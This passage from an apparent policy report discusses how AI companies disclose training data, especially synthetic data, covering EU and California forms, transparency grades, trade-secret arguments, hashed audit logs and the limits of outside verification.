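| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

In August, the AI Accountability Lab complained that many summaries were very hard to find and that companies often didn't make clear which models they covered. No company had provided the list of crawled websites that the form requires. The lab also found vague language about synthetic data, even though the form has specific fields for it. The lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model's section on synthetic and other data 51% for transparency and 41% for usefulness, and notes that Anthropic did not list its generators.

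In these grades, the lab counts optional fields as compulsory to reward companies that volunteer more, so a C doesn't prove that a company broke the law. The grades also measure how well a company filled in the form, not how well it knows its data. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 scored 0% for the usefulness of its section on synthetic and other data, and the problem Blankvoort and colleagues describe is that the company named its generators in the wrong field. Anthropic's section for Claude Opus 5 scored 100% for "correctness", but the assessors had no access to the training data, so they can hardly have confirmed what Anthropic wrote.

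### The case for secrecy

Companies have a reason to disclose little, because how they choose and process training data accounts for much of what makes one model better than another, and competitors could copy it. Goodwin calls this the "secret recipe" and notes that neither California's law nor any official guidance makes clear how much detail is enough. By mid-January 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued California's attorney general, arguing among other things that the law unconstitutionally forces companies to give up trade secrets. The European Commission accepted part of the trade-secret argument when it designed its form, and gives trade secrets as the reason for requiring different levels of detail for different sources.

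The argument that disclosure would help competitors is strong for the prompts used to produce machine-written data. A list of websites only tells a competitor where to start crawling, but a set of prompts and the name of the generator would let the competitor produce much the same dataset within weeks. The argument is much weaker for a rough percentage of synthetic data. Arcee AI published how much synthetic text it obtained for Trinity Large, and it is hard to see how OpenAI's rivals could copy GPT-6 Astra just by learning that, say, a third of its data was synthetic. The argument is weaker still for the names of generators already on sale, since OpenAI named three of its own.

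A company can keep records from the public and still show them to auditors. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that it could publish signed references to entries in its log, with hashes and a few harmless details, and keep the entries themselves private. An auditor who later gained access could check that nobody had changed them. The audit would depend on the quality of the log, which the public still couldn't judge.

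### What outsiders can find out

Shen and colleagues distinguish describing data from giving access to it. Access can mean answering whether a given document is in the training set, releasing a sample or the prompts that produced it, or releasing everything. The EU summaries and California filings are descriptions. An outsider with only the finished model can hardly check them, and the existing tests need candidate texts. Shen and colleagues point out that a company's omissions are especially hard to prove, because nobody knows what to test for.

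The public documents show that GPT-6 Astra trained on machine-written data. They name three generators and give some broad purposes, which covers part of the data's origin and a little of its purpose. An outsider can learn almost nothing about the data's content beyond its general type, and nothing about its effect.

Knowing only the name of the model that generated the training data can still be useful. Suppose a researcher notices that GPT-6 Astra has an odd habit, such as inventing links in answers on sensitive topics. The researcher can check whether GPT-5.5, the named generator, does the same, because it is a public model. If it does, the habit may have passed to GPT-6 Astra through the synthetic data. This check isn't possible for Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic names no generators. But even for GPT-6 Astra a match would prove little, since both models could have picked up the habit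 from the same web pages or from similar human feedback. To find the cause, someone would have to find the examples that GPT-5.5 wrote, see how many contain invented links, and train a model without them. Only OpenAI can do that, and it would need to have kept the examples and recorded which model wrote each one.
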